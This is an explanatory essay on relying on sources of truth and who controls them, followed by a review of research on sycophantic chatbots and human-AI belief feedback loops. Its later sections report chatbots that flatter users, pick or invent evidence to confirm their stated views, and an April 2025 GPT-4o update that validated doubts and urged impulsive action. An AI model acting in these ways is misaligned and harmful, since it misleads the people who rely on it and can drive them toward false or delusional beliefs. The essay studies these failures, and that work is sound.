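# Reliable sources of truth: how they protect people from delusion and capture, and who should own them

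## What it means to depend on a source of truth

Epistemic dependence means believing something on the word of a person, institution or machine whose grounds one cannot check. Most people hold most of their beliefs this way, including those about medicine, distant wars and the age of the Earth. Philosophers study when such beliefs are reasonable and how they go wrong in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with how people get knowledge from one another. It also matters in practice who owns and runs the sources people depend on, because an owner can change them.

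A reader in Singapore could learn from The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) that US unemployment fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November. The newspaper took the story from Reuters, a news agency, which took the figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the US Labor Department. The Bureau calculated it from a household survey that asked people whether they had a job and whether they were looking for one. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) distinguishes this survey from the separate count of jobs on employers' payrolls. The reader has met none of the people surveyed. She can check almost nothing except that 6.9 million unemployed divided by a labour force of 170.5 million is 4%.

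### Why deferring can be rational

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that people can rationally rely on evidence that only someone else has. Suppose A has evidence for a claim, and B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig held that B's belief in the claim is rational even if B has made no inquiry, lacks the training to make one, and cannot judge A's evidence or perhaps even follow it. Otherwise people would become less rational as their culture learned more, since each of them could check a smaller share of what it knew. Hardwig thought the older ideal of a responsible thinker who relies on her own judgement, associated with Descartes and Kant, was unrealistic and led to worse beliefs.

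B's reasons concern A's competence, though, and bear on p only through A. The case for p gets no stronger when B finds out that A has evidence, and a chain of people trusting people has to end with someone who examined the evidence. Hardwig concluded that B has no evidence for p. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that step but accepts that B depends on A. The disagreement matters little here, because Hardwig himself thought that most of his conclusions would stand as long as B's reasons depend on A's.

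Hardwig went further, arguing that someone who tried to think for herself about everything would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Asking other doctors to check what her doctor says only adds more experts she has to trust, and if she raises objections, she has to let the experts judge whether they are any good. He allowed that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure. When the experts themselves disagree, she may have to suspend judgement. A layperson can sometimes discover an expert's stake or a threat to his job without knowing anything about his subject, which is one reason the ownership of a source matters to the people who use it.

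Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not know where a given number in the paper came from. Hardwig saw two ways to describe this. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

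### Anchors, drift and capture

A *reference source* is a record or institution that others use to settle what is true, such as an archive, a statistical series, an encyclopedia or a fact-check. It is an *anchor* if its content does not depend on what the person consulting it already believes. (This is different from "anchoring bias" in psychology.) The Bureau's figure is 4.0% whether a reader expected 3% or 9%. A friend who always agrees is not an anchor, and neither is a strongly sycophantic chatbot, which tends to validate what a user says whether or not it is true. Anchors can be wrong, as a stopped clock can, and a wrong one misleads everybody who relies on it in the same direction.

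*Drift* is the gradual movement of beliefs away from the facts without any single large error. It may end in delusion, though most drift does not. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", so a belief can be badly mistaken without being a delusion. *Capture* happens when one party gains enough control over a source to distort what its users believe. An anchor protects its users from their own drift but exposes them to capture, because anyone who distorts the source can affect all of them at once.

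### Three ways a source fails

A source can be wrong without anyone lying. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that employers added 60,000 jobs in September 2026, then cut the figure to 3,000. IBTimes UK attributed the revision to late reports from employers and recalculated seasonal factors. Anyone who trusted the first estimate was wrong about job growth that month.

What a source reports may be true but selective. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reported November's low unemployment rate alongside the 178,000 people who left the workforce that month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and looking for it, so the rate can fall because people stop looking. A reader who saw only the 4% rate might draw a wrong conclusion from a correct figure. A reader could also overcorrect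 by assuming that most of those who left were discouraged jobseekers. The number of people outside the labour force who said they wanted a job fell by 547,000 in the same month, which is evidence against that explanation. Economists pointed to retirements and tighter immigration, but the monthly data cannot establish the cause.

A source may also be true but unavailable because the publisher has withdrawn it, it sits behind a paywall, or it appeared only at a professional conference that outsiders never hear about. These problems have different remedies. A second, independent count can expose a false figure, but it does little for someone whose sources all accurately report the same part of the story. Recovering a lost record requires a surviving copy.

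### How a layperson can choose

Hardwig's advice to defer is hard to follow, because someone who cannot judge the evidence will also struggle to judge the expert. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagined a novice choosing between two rival experts and listed five kinds of evidence she might use: their arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals (including credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

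A novice cannot check most of the premises in experts' arguments, so the arguments are of limited help to her. She can notice when one expert keeps answering the other's points and the other never replies, which Goldman counted as some sign of superior expertise. But he warned against reading much into quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too.

Interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap is a good reason to ask who paid for a study, although it does not show which group was right, and companies may prefer to pay for studies of their more promising drugs.

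Agreement among experts is trickier. Write X(H) for "expert X believes hypothesis H", and likewise for Y. In Goldman's analysis, the weight of learning that both believe H is

$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\wedge H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\wedge \neg H)}$$

The first fraction measures how strongly X's opinion alone supports H, and the second measures how much Y's agreement adds. If Y repeats whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second fraction equal 1, and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by following X 80% of the time regardless of whether H is true, because both probabilities are then 0.8. Suppose X is three times as likely to believe H when it is true as when it is false. Agreement from a second expert who is equally good and fully independent raises the ratio from 3 to 9, while agreement from a thousand people who repeat whatever X believes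 leaves it at 3.

The philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey have objected that agreement can count as evidence even when it is not independent. Most scientists who accept climate change have never analysed the data themselves, but they had good reasons for choosing whom to trust. The objection is stronger against the slogan "ignore followers" than against the formula, because a careful follower is less likely to go along with a mistake, which raises the second fraction above 1.

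Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Ordinary people in 2000 could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer whose predictions are repeatedly right shows her expertise to people who know no astronomy, and gives them some reason to trust her students too.

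Goldman called his verdict mixed on whether laypeople can settle disputes between experts by checking track records, credentials and consensus. A juror cannot research an expert witness's past record, and a bias that runs through a whole discipline makes both its credentials and its consensus unreliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about these methods.

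The tests don't all work equally well on the unemployment rate. Nobody can directly observe that the rate was 4.0%, even later, so the track-record test is of little use. A reader can instead look for a figure collected another way. The Straits Times noted that new claims for unemployment benefits fell to their lowest in more than 57 years shortly before the November figures came out. That count comes from applications for benefits and doesn't depend on the household survey. It adds some support, but the Labor Department publishes both numbers, so a captured department could distort both.

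### Why a misled person can feel well anchored

Goldman's novice starts without taking a side, but most people already trust somebody. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018) distinguishes two ways a network of trusted sources can mislead people. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps by accident. For example, someone who gets all her news from friends who are aesthetics professors may hear a lot about opera but miss her country's slide into fascism, even if her friends are reliable. In an echo chamber, members hear outsiders but have learned to trust them far less than insiders, and to belong they must accept the beliefs that justify this difference in trust.

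Contrary information that can burst a bubble may strengthen an echo chamber. If a leader has told his followers that outsiders will call them lunatics, each outsider who does so confirms his prediction. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer went in with a rifle, found no children and gave himself up. Users of the forum where the theory had grown decided he was a paid actor.

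Nguyen then imagines a teenager raised in an echo chamber. She looks up new sources, checks their credentials and revises her trust when predictions come true, as a careful reasoner should. The problem is that she uses her background beliefs to vet every new source. She finds plenty of sources that agree, but she would have rejected any that didn't fit those beliefs. Even a reliable source she already has is no use to her if she has learned in advance to discount it.

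Some communication researchers doubt that echo chambers are common, because liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles, since an echo chamber can survive any amount of outside reading. That seems right, but it also makes echo chambers harder to detect from data on what people read. He proposes escaping an echo chamber through a "social epistemic reboot", in which a person sets aside her beliefs about whom to trust and starts again, listening to every source. His real-life example is Derek Black, the son of a neo-Nazi, who left the movement after a Jewish fellow student kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. One person's story is weak evidence for a general remedy, and Nguyen does not say how anyone could build such trust reliably.

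### The case for thinking for oneself

Critics worry that deference can harm the people who defer. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that even accurate answers from language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do harm, because people who can get correct results without understanding them have less reason to understand anything. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) names handing over mental work to machines as one of three main ways AI could damage collective knowledge, along with manipulation and feedback loops.

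Hardwig's reply still holds against the demand that people verify everything for themselves, but it is weaker if they do so only on subjects they choose. Nobody has time to verify the unemployment rate, her prescriptions and the safety of a bridge, and trying would leave her worse informed about all three. Hardwig granted, though, that people choose where to become independent, and Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* defends independence as the right ideal for experts. Goldman's formula suggests one reason, since a consensus of experts who merely copied one another would be no stronger evidence than a single opinion. So a society needs some people who check the Bureau's methods for themselves, and everyone else needs a way to hear from them.

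### What it means to own a source

Laypeople can also ask who controls a source. "Ownership" is too imprecise a word for this because it covers several powers, called control rights, that different parties may hold.

| Control right | What the holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Change the content | The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of September's job gains |
| Delete | Remove content | A publisher takes an old article off its website |
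| Host | Keep the source running or switch it off | A server company closes a customer's account |
| Fund | Pay for the work or stop paying | Drug companies sponsor studies of their own drugs |
| Appoint staff | Choose who does the work | A newspaper's proprietor picks the editor |
| Grant access | Decide who may read | A journal admits subscribers only |
| Permit copying | Let others keep and pass on copies | JSTOR, a nonprofit archive of journals, bars readers from downloading whole issues without permission |

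Several parties hold these rights over the US unemployment rate. Congress funds the Bureau, the president nominates its commissioner, its staff revise the figures, and newspapers copy them without needing permission. Editing can make a source false, while deletion, hosting and access affect whether people can reach it. Funding and appointments act more slowly, often by changing which questions the staff investigate. Copying limits some of the other powers. Once thousands of people have November's figure, nobody can quietly alter it, although whoever funds and staffs the Bureau can still affect December's.

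## How an agreeable chatbot misleads even a perfect reasoner

A source that nobody has captured can still mislead people if its answers depend on what they already believe. Sycophantic chatbots work this way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count a chatbot as sycophantic if it affirms a user's false belief, even one the user only implies. For example, a user might ask why climate experts lie, and the chatbot might answer without pointing out that the question assumes they do.

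### Where sycophancy comes from

To build a chatbot, companies train a "base model" to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and the company trains a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people will prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

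If people like being agreed with, the reward model learns that too. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this makes a chatbot more sycophantic. In the idealised form of RLHF that they analyse, training changes the probability of an answer y to a prompt x according to its reward r:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here β measures how strongly training optimises for the reward r. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added pressure from a mistaken user, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger batch made sycophancy more common on those prompts but rarer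 on prompts where correction scored higher, so optimising for human approval doesn't always make a chatbot more sycophantic.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well in most tests before launch, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release.

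Human approval is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. Base models already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and leaned further if the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason. Every later version that could be compared with its base model gave in to such objections more often. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in most often after fine-tuning on example answers, and training on preferences then reduced this. The study mainly covered small models in two-turn exchanges, so the pattern may differ in long conversations. The results suggest that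 a company could stop using thumbs-up ratings and still have a sycophantic chatbot.

### Updating in odds

Sycophancy would be less worrying if it only fooled careless people. To find out whether it does, researchers have modelled a user who never makes a mistake in weighing evidence. She follows Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

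When she sees evidence E, she multiplies her odds on a hypothesis H by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely E is if H is true as if H is false. Suppose she starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises her odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and a second raises them to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Each such report adds ln 1.5, about 0.41, to her log-odds.

To choose the right ratio, she has to know how the report came about. A chatbot that would confirm her opinion whatever the facts has a ratio of 1, like Goldman's expert who only repeats a colleague, so its report should not change her odds. If she wrongly thinks it is impartial, she will multiply her odds by 1.5 and get the wrong result, even though her reasoning is faultless.

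### A conversation in four steps

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this user talking to a chatbot about a yes-or-no fact. The example is whether vaccines are safe, and in the simulations they are. The user starts out believing there is a 50% chance that vaccines are safe, and each round has four steps.

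1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot sees two new pieces of evidence, such as the result of a study and a news story about a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each points towards safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous.
3. The bot picks one of the two to report. When it replies impartially, it picks at random and reports truthfully. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
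4. The user updates her odds, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. Such a reply backs whatever she said last, and the bot never steers her toward either answer on its own.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every sycophancy rate π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a "catastrophic" delusional spiral whenever the user reached 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous. They also varied the bot and the user. A factual bot can choose which true evidence to report but can't invent any, much like a chatbot that cites real sources after training that rewards approval. A naive user assumes the bot is impartial. An informed user knows it may be sycophantic, so she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and revises her estimate as the conversation continues.

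| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| **Bot that can invent evidence** | Spirals rise from almost none at π = 0 to half of all conversations at π = 1 | Spirals are far rarer; they are significantly above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, and decline from about 0.6 |
| **Factual bot** | Spirals are rarer than with the inventing bot, but rise with π and are significantly above baseline even at 0.1 | Spirals are rarer than for naive users, but rise with π and are significantly above baseline from 0.2 |

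The two columns use different scales. PPC Land, a trade news site, notes that the vertical axis stops at 1.5% for informed users and 60% for naive ones.

The figure is one half at π = 1 because the inventing bot passes on nothing about the world, so the user becomes convinced of one answer or the other depending largely on which opinion she happened to voice first. Naive users spiralled less often at every rate above zero when the bot invented evidence at random instead of to match their opinions. Random errors partly cancel out, but a sycophantic error makes the user more likely to repeat the opinion that produced it.

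### How many independent readings undo one false confirmation

The calculations here use the settings of Chandra and colleagues but do not appear in their paper. A naive user multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each report that supports her. She needs 12 such reports, net of any that point the other way, to go from even odds to more than 99% sure (about 130 to 1). Someone who began 90% sure that vaccines were safe would need 17 to become 99% sure they were not. Both numbers are small compared with the 100 rounds in a conversation.

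Now suppose she also consults a source that takes no notice of her opinion and reports one piece of evidence at random. Since vaccines are safe, the report moves her towards the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4. On average her log-odds move towards the truth by

$$0.6\ln 1.5-0.4\ln 1.5=0.2\ln 1.5\approx 0.08$$

One false confirmation from the chatbot moves the reasoner's log-odds away from the truth by the full ln 1.5, so she needs about five independent readings, on average, to offset it. Checking the facts once after a week of agreeable conversation will rarely be enough.

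A more accurate source does better. If it is right nine times out of ten and she weighs it accordingly, one reading moves her log-odds by 0.8 × ln 9 on average, or about 1.76, which slightly more than offsets four false confirmations. If she treats it like a headline worth a factor of 1.5, one reading offsets less than one false confirmation. An anchor must therefore be independent of the user's opinion, and she must also consult it often or give it heavy weight, which is justified only if the anchor is accurate.

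### Misleading someone with true statements

The factual bot still causes spirals, which may seem odd because the user sees a lot of true evidence over 100 rounds, most of the evidence in the world supports the truth, and the bot has only two items to choose from each round.

The same settings show that two items are enough. Each item has a 40% chance of pointing towards danger, so the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic factual bot will have a true report to support her in 64% of rounds, while an impartial bot would give her one in 40%. If she says that they are safe, the sycophantic bot can support her in 84% of rounds. The effect on her belief therefore depends on which opinion she voices more often. While she is undecided, the evidence still moves her towards the truth on average. Once she is more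 than about 71% sure of the false answer, it moves her further from the truth on average. Three true but misleading reports in a row at the start would take her past that point, to 77%.

Preventing the bot from making things up still helps. If a user is already almost certain that vaccines are dangerous, a bot that can make things up leaves her worse off on average when π is above about 0.17, while a bot limited to facts does so only above about 0.42. Chandra and colleagues still found extra spirals at 0.1 with both bots, partly because they counted every user who ever reached 99% certainty, including those whom later evidence would have made less certain.

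A source known to be agreeable is more informative when it disagrees than when it agrees. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous, and what she knows to be a fully sycophantic factual bot backs her up. The bot had an 84% chance of doing this if she was right and a 64% chance if she was wrong, so she should multiply the odds in favor of her view by about 1.3 instead of 1.5. If the bot contradicts her, both pieces of evidence must have gone against her, so she should multiply the odds against her view by 2.25.

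### Why knowing about sycophancy is not complete protection

When π is high, informed users work out that the bot is unreliable, stop listening and stay near 50%. They avoid delusion but learn almost nothing about vaccines. They have more trouble when π is moderate, because many replies are honest and they can't tell which. They sometimes mistake a run of flattering replies for good evidence.

For informed users, the factual bot was more dangerous than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting among true facts leaves fewer statistical traces for the user to detect. Another reason may be that a true report carries some information even when a sycophant chose it, so a sensible user keeps listening to a factual bot for longer than she would to one that makes things up.

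Chandra and colleagues compare this result with a well-known one in economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a judge who knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions. He chooses what kind of investigation to run, but the law requires him to report the outcome in full. If he chose one that always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each person it incriminates is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge is right to convict all 60, even though she knows precisely how he designed the investigation.

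The comparison is useful but loose. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot hide a result once he has it, but the factual bot works entirely by hiding results. The prosecutor also wants a particular verdict, while the bot has no preferred answer. Both cases show that a person can know exactly how someone shapes her evidence and still do what suits him.

The judge's beliefs are still accurate. When she thinks a defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, half of such defendants are. Bayes' rule protects the informed user in a similar way. If her picture of the bot is accurate, her average odds on the false answer never rise above their starting value. Odds that start even can therefore reach 99 to 1 in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of π that she considered possible. This limit, which is not in the paper, explains why the chart for informed users only needs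 to go up to 1.5%.

It also changes how to read the paper's title. An ideal Bayesian who understands her chatbot seldom spirals, while one who wrongly thinks it is impartial may do so half the time. Most of the damage in the model requires both sycophancy and misplaced trust. Chandra and colleagues answer that small rates matter at scale, and quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". That is a fair reason to reduce sycophancy itself. The paper emphasizes the failure of warnings, but its simulations suggest that warnings are more valuable than this implies, at least if users take them in.

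### The circular update

Batista and Griffiths (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a shorter argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, then tested it on people. In their model, a user has seen data $d_0$ and believes each of several hypotheses $h$ to degree $p(h\mid d_0)$. She picks one, $h^*$, with probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot, which replies with an example $d_1$. If the chatbot draws its examples from the world, her beliefs converge over many rounds on the hypothesis that predicts the world best.

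A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from what h* predicts, and she mistakes them for independent evidence. Averaging over the hypotheses she might name and the examples she might get, her belief in any hypothesis h after one round is

$$\sum_{d_1}\frac{p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'}p(d_1\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)}\;\sum_{h^*}p(d_1\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0)=p(h\mid d_0)$$

The sum in the denominator equals the sum over h*, so they cancel. This leaves her original belief multiplied by the total probability of all possible examples, which is 1, so on average she learns nothing from the conversation.

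An agreeable chatbot keeps giving each user examples that fit her own hypothesis, so she grows more and more confident in it. If 100 users each gave the true hypothesis a 10% chance at the start, about 10 will end up sure of the truth and about 90 sure of something false. Their only mistake is to think that the examples came from the world, when the chatbot chose them to fit. None of them avoids contrary evidence or wants to be right.

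### Testing it on people

Batista and Griffiths used a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Many guess something too narrow, such as "increases by 2", and try sequences like 8-10-12, which fit both their guess and the broader rule. In Batista and Griffiths's version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. They recruited 557 people online to play three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat. In each round, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

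The researchers changed what the chatbot showed to different groups:

| Sequences the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's default choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, and became slightly more confident. Those who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. The chatbot could mislead people without lying, since an example such as 8-10-12 satisfies the real rule. In a fifth group, the chatbot was instructed to praise participants but not told which sequences to show, and 11.8% found the rule. This fits the idea that the choice of examples matters more than the flattery, but with about 100 people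 in each group, the gap between 11.8% and 5.9% could easily be chance.

Random sequences also did better than contradictory ones. Batista and Griffiths had not planned this comparison, so the result is only a hint, but it is what one would expect if what matters is that the evidence is independent of the user's opinion. When a chatbot always contradicts its user, what she sees still depends on her opinion. About 70% of the people who saw random sequences never found the rule, and the large fall in confidence shows that many had learned only that their guess was wrong, though that is better than becoming more confident in a wrong guess.

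Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The contradicting chatbot did not significantly beat the confirming one at helping people find the rule, and it beat the default chatbot only narrowly, on a one-sided test. The large gap between random sequences and the default came from an exploratory analysis. About 16% of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses, and uneven drop-out like this can distort a comparison. The typical participant also spent under six minutes on an abstract puzzle, with one model and little at stake. Batista and Griffiths say it is not yet known whether the same thing happens with political or social beliefs, where people start with stronger views.

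### What the models leave out

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. She does reason ideally, but the chatbot is her only source, so a real person who reasons badly could still do better by closing the app and asking a doctor. On the other hand, real people may not want to discount flattery. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some users who noticed it became warier, while others accepted it or even liked it.

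Nobody knows what value of π describes a real chatbot. Chandra and colleagues use a rough estimate of 50% to 70%, based on tests of leading models by Fanous and colleagues in 2025. Batista and Griffiths report that models in the same tests switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases, so the estimate depends heavily on what one counts. A real chatbot's rate may also vary by subject and change over a long conversation, while the simulated bot's rate is fixed.

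Both models follow one user at a time, so they omit what happens when the user's beliefs reach other people or the next chatbot's training data. They also reduce conversation to an exchange of evidence. Chandra and colleagues note that people in real spirals often spend excessive time with the chatbot and withdraw from friends and family, which would cut them off from the independent evidence they need. Chatbots also offer users more than evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages.

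## How beliefs drift when people and AI models learn from each other

A person who picks up a false belief from a chatbot may repeat it to friends or post it online, where it can end up in the text that trains the next chatbot. Whether the error spreads or dies out depends on how much weight people and AI systems give evidence from outside this loop. Researchers have modeled such loops in several ways and reached different conclusions about how much outside evidence is enough to stop an error from spreading.

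### A small pull towards the truth

Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, modelled people who keep averaging their opinions with one another while the truth also pulls on some of them. Each opinion is a number between 0 and 1. In every round, person i averages all the opinions that lie close enough to her own, including hers, and moves to

$$x_i(t+1)=\alpha_i T+(1-\alpha_i)\times(\text{average of nearby opinions})$$

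Here $T$ is the truth, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight she gives to what she learns about it directly, for example by running experiments or looking things up. Someone with $\alpha_i = 0$ listens only to other people.

Suppose everyone in a group believes 0.2 when the truth is 0.8. If α = 0.1 for all of them, each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The group moves to 0.26, then 0.314, and after 22 rounds it has closed 90% of the gap. If α = 0, members only average each other's opinions, which are all 0.2, so the group stays at 0.2 however long they talk.

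Hegselmann and Krause proved that, under fairly weak conditions on how people exchange opinions, a group will agree on the truth if every member has at least a slight inclination to seek it. They also proved that a single truth-seeker can sometimes lead everyone else to the truth.

In an invented group of ten, everyone starts at 0.2, only one person seeks the truth, and people ignore opinions more than 0.2 away from their own. If the seeker has α = 0.1, she moves to 0.26, stays within range and slowly draws the others after her, though the group needs about 230 rounds to close 90% of the gap. If she has α = 0.5, she jumps to 0.5, the others stop listening, and she reaches the truth alone while they stay at 0.2 forever. Glass and Glass compared variations of the model and found that raising the proportion of seekers had little effect on whether the society converged on the truth where access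 to it was more restricted.

The model rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that T reaches the seekers undistorted. If their source reported 0.5 instead of 0.8, the group would settle on 0.5 just as reliably. The second is that α stays fixed, so nobody becomes too confident to pay attention to new evidence.

### When confidence feeds on itself

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model one AI system and N − 1 people who try to estimate an unknown number and whose confidence can grow. Everyone takes a fresh, noisy measurement of this number in each round. The AI also learns from everyone's current belief and broadcasts its own, which people combine with their measurements. More confident beliefs get more weight, but the AI discounts people's confidence by a factor λ₁, and people discount the AI's by λ₂.

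People go wrong by treating the AI's estimate as independent when it already contains their own. They count their evidence twice, the AI learns the inflated version, and they count it again. Each trip around the loop multiplies confidence by

$$g=(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

Qiu and colleagues proved that everyone converges on the truth if g is at most 1, and that the probability of this is zero if g is above 1. With 100 people, lock-in occurs even if each side gives the other only slightly more than a tenth of the weight that the other's stated confidence would deserve.

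Their equations imply that at g = 0.9 the loop counts any one measurement at most ten times. People become overconfident, but old and new measurements eventually count about equally and the noise averages out. At g = 1.1, a measurement that has gone round the loop 50 times counts about 1,280 times as much as a new one, so any error in the early measurements becomes practically permanent.

This explains why Hegselmann and Krause's groups can reach the truth with very little contact with it, while these groups miss it despite having much more. In the older model, the truth always gets a share α of the weight, but here its share shrinks towards zero. A reliable source of truth is of little use to someone so sure of her view that she barely changes it after consulting the source. Each person's own measurements, kept separate, would still average out to the truth, so it may help people to write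 down what they have found before asking a chatbot.

The double counting seems realistic, because companies train chatbots on users' preferences and many users think of a chatbot as an outside party. The threshold is harder to apply, because it depends on the AI adding up its users' confidence. If the AI averaged their beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and g would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues grant that trust tends to fall as a group grows. They leave out fact-checking and whatever AI systems learn without human help, both of which work against lock-in.

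They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, which the others treated as expert advice. On all four topics, the group converged to around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The topics had no agreed right answer, so this convergence is not evidence of false belief. Some of it may come from the model's own biases, because every participant was the same model and no new evidence arrived.

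The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. OpenAI has long since replaced both models. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They measured diversity as the average size of the smallest branch containing two randomly picked concepts. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

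Diversity in these concepts fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. In a further analysis of the most active 1% of users, which controlled for user identity, diversity fell after updates on all six measures. Only two of these declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure narrowly missed significance.

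Qiu and colleagues say the results partially support their hypothesis, and that they aren't sure why the drops occurred. They are right to be cautious, because people's requests are an imperfect guide to their beliefs, and a new version may attract different tasks. The researchers suggest randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

### Many aggregators or one

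An AI system that pools opinions could also improve them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each get one noisy signal about the truth, then repeatedly average their opinions with those of the people they listen to. The group's best possible estimate is the plain average of all the signals, but it usually falls short of this because some people have too many listeners, especially if a majority group mostly listens to itself. An AI that gives more weight to neglected voices could correct the imbalance.

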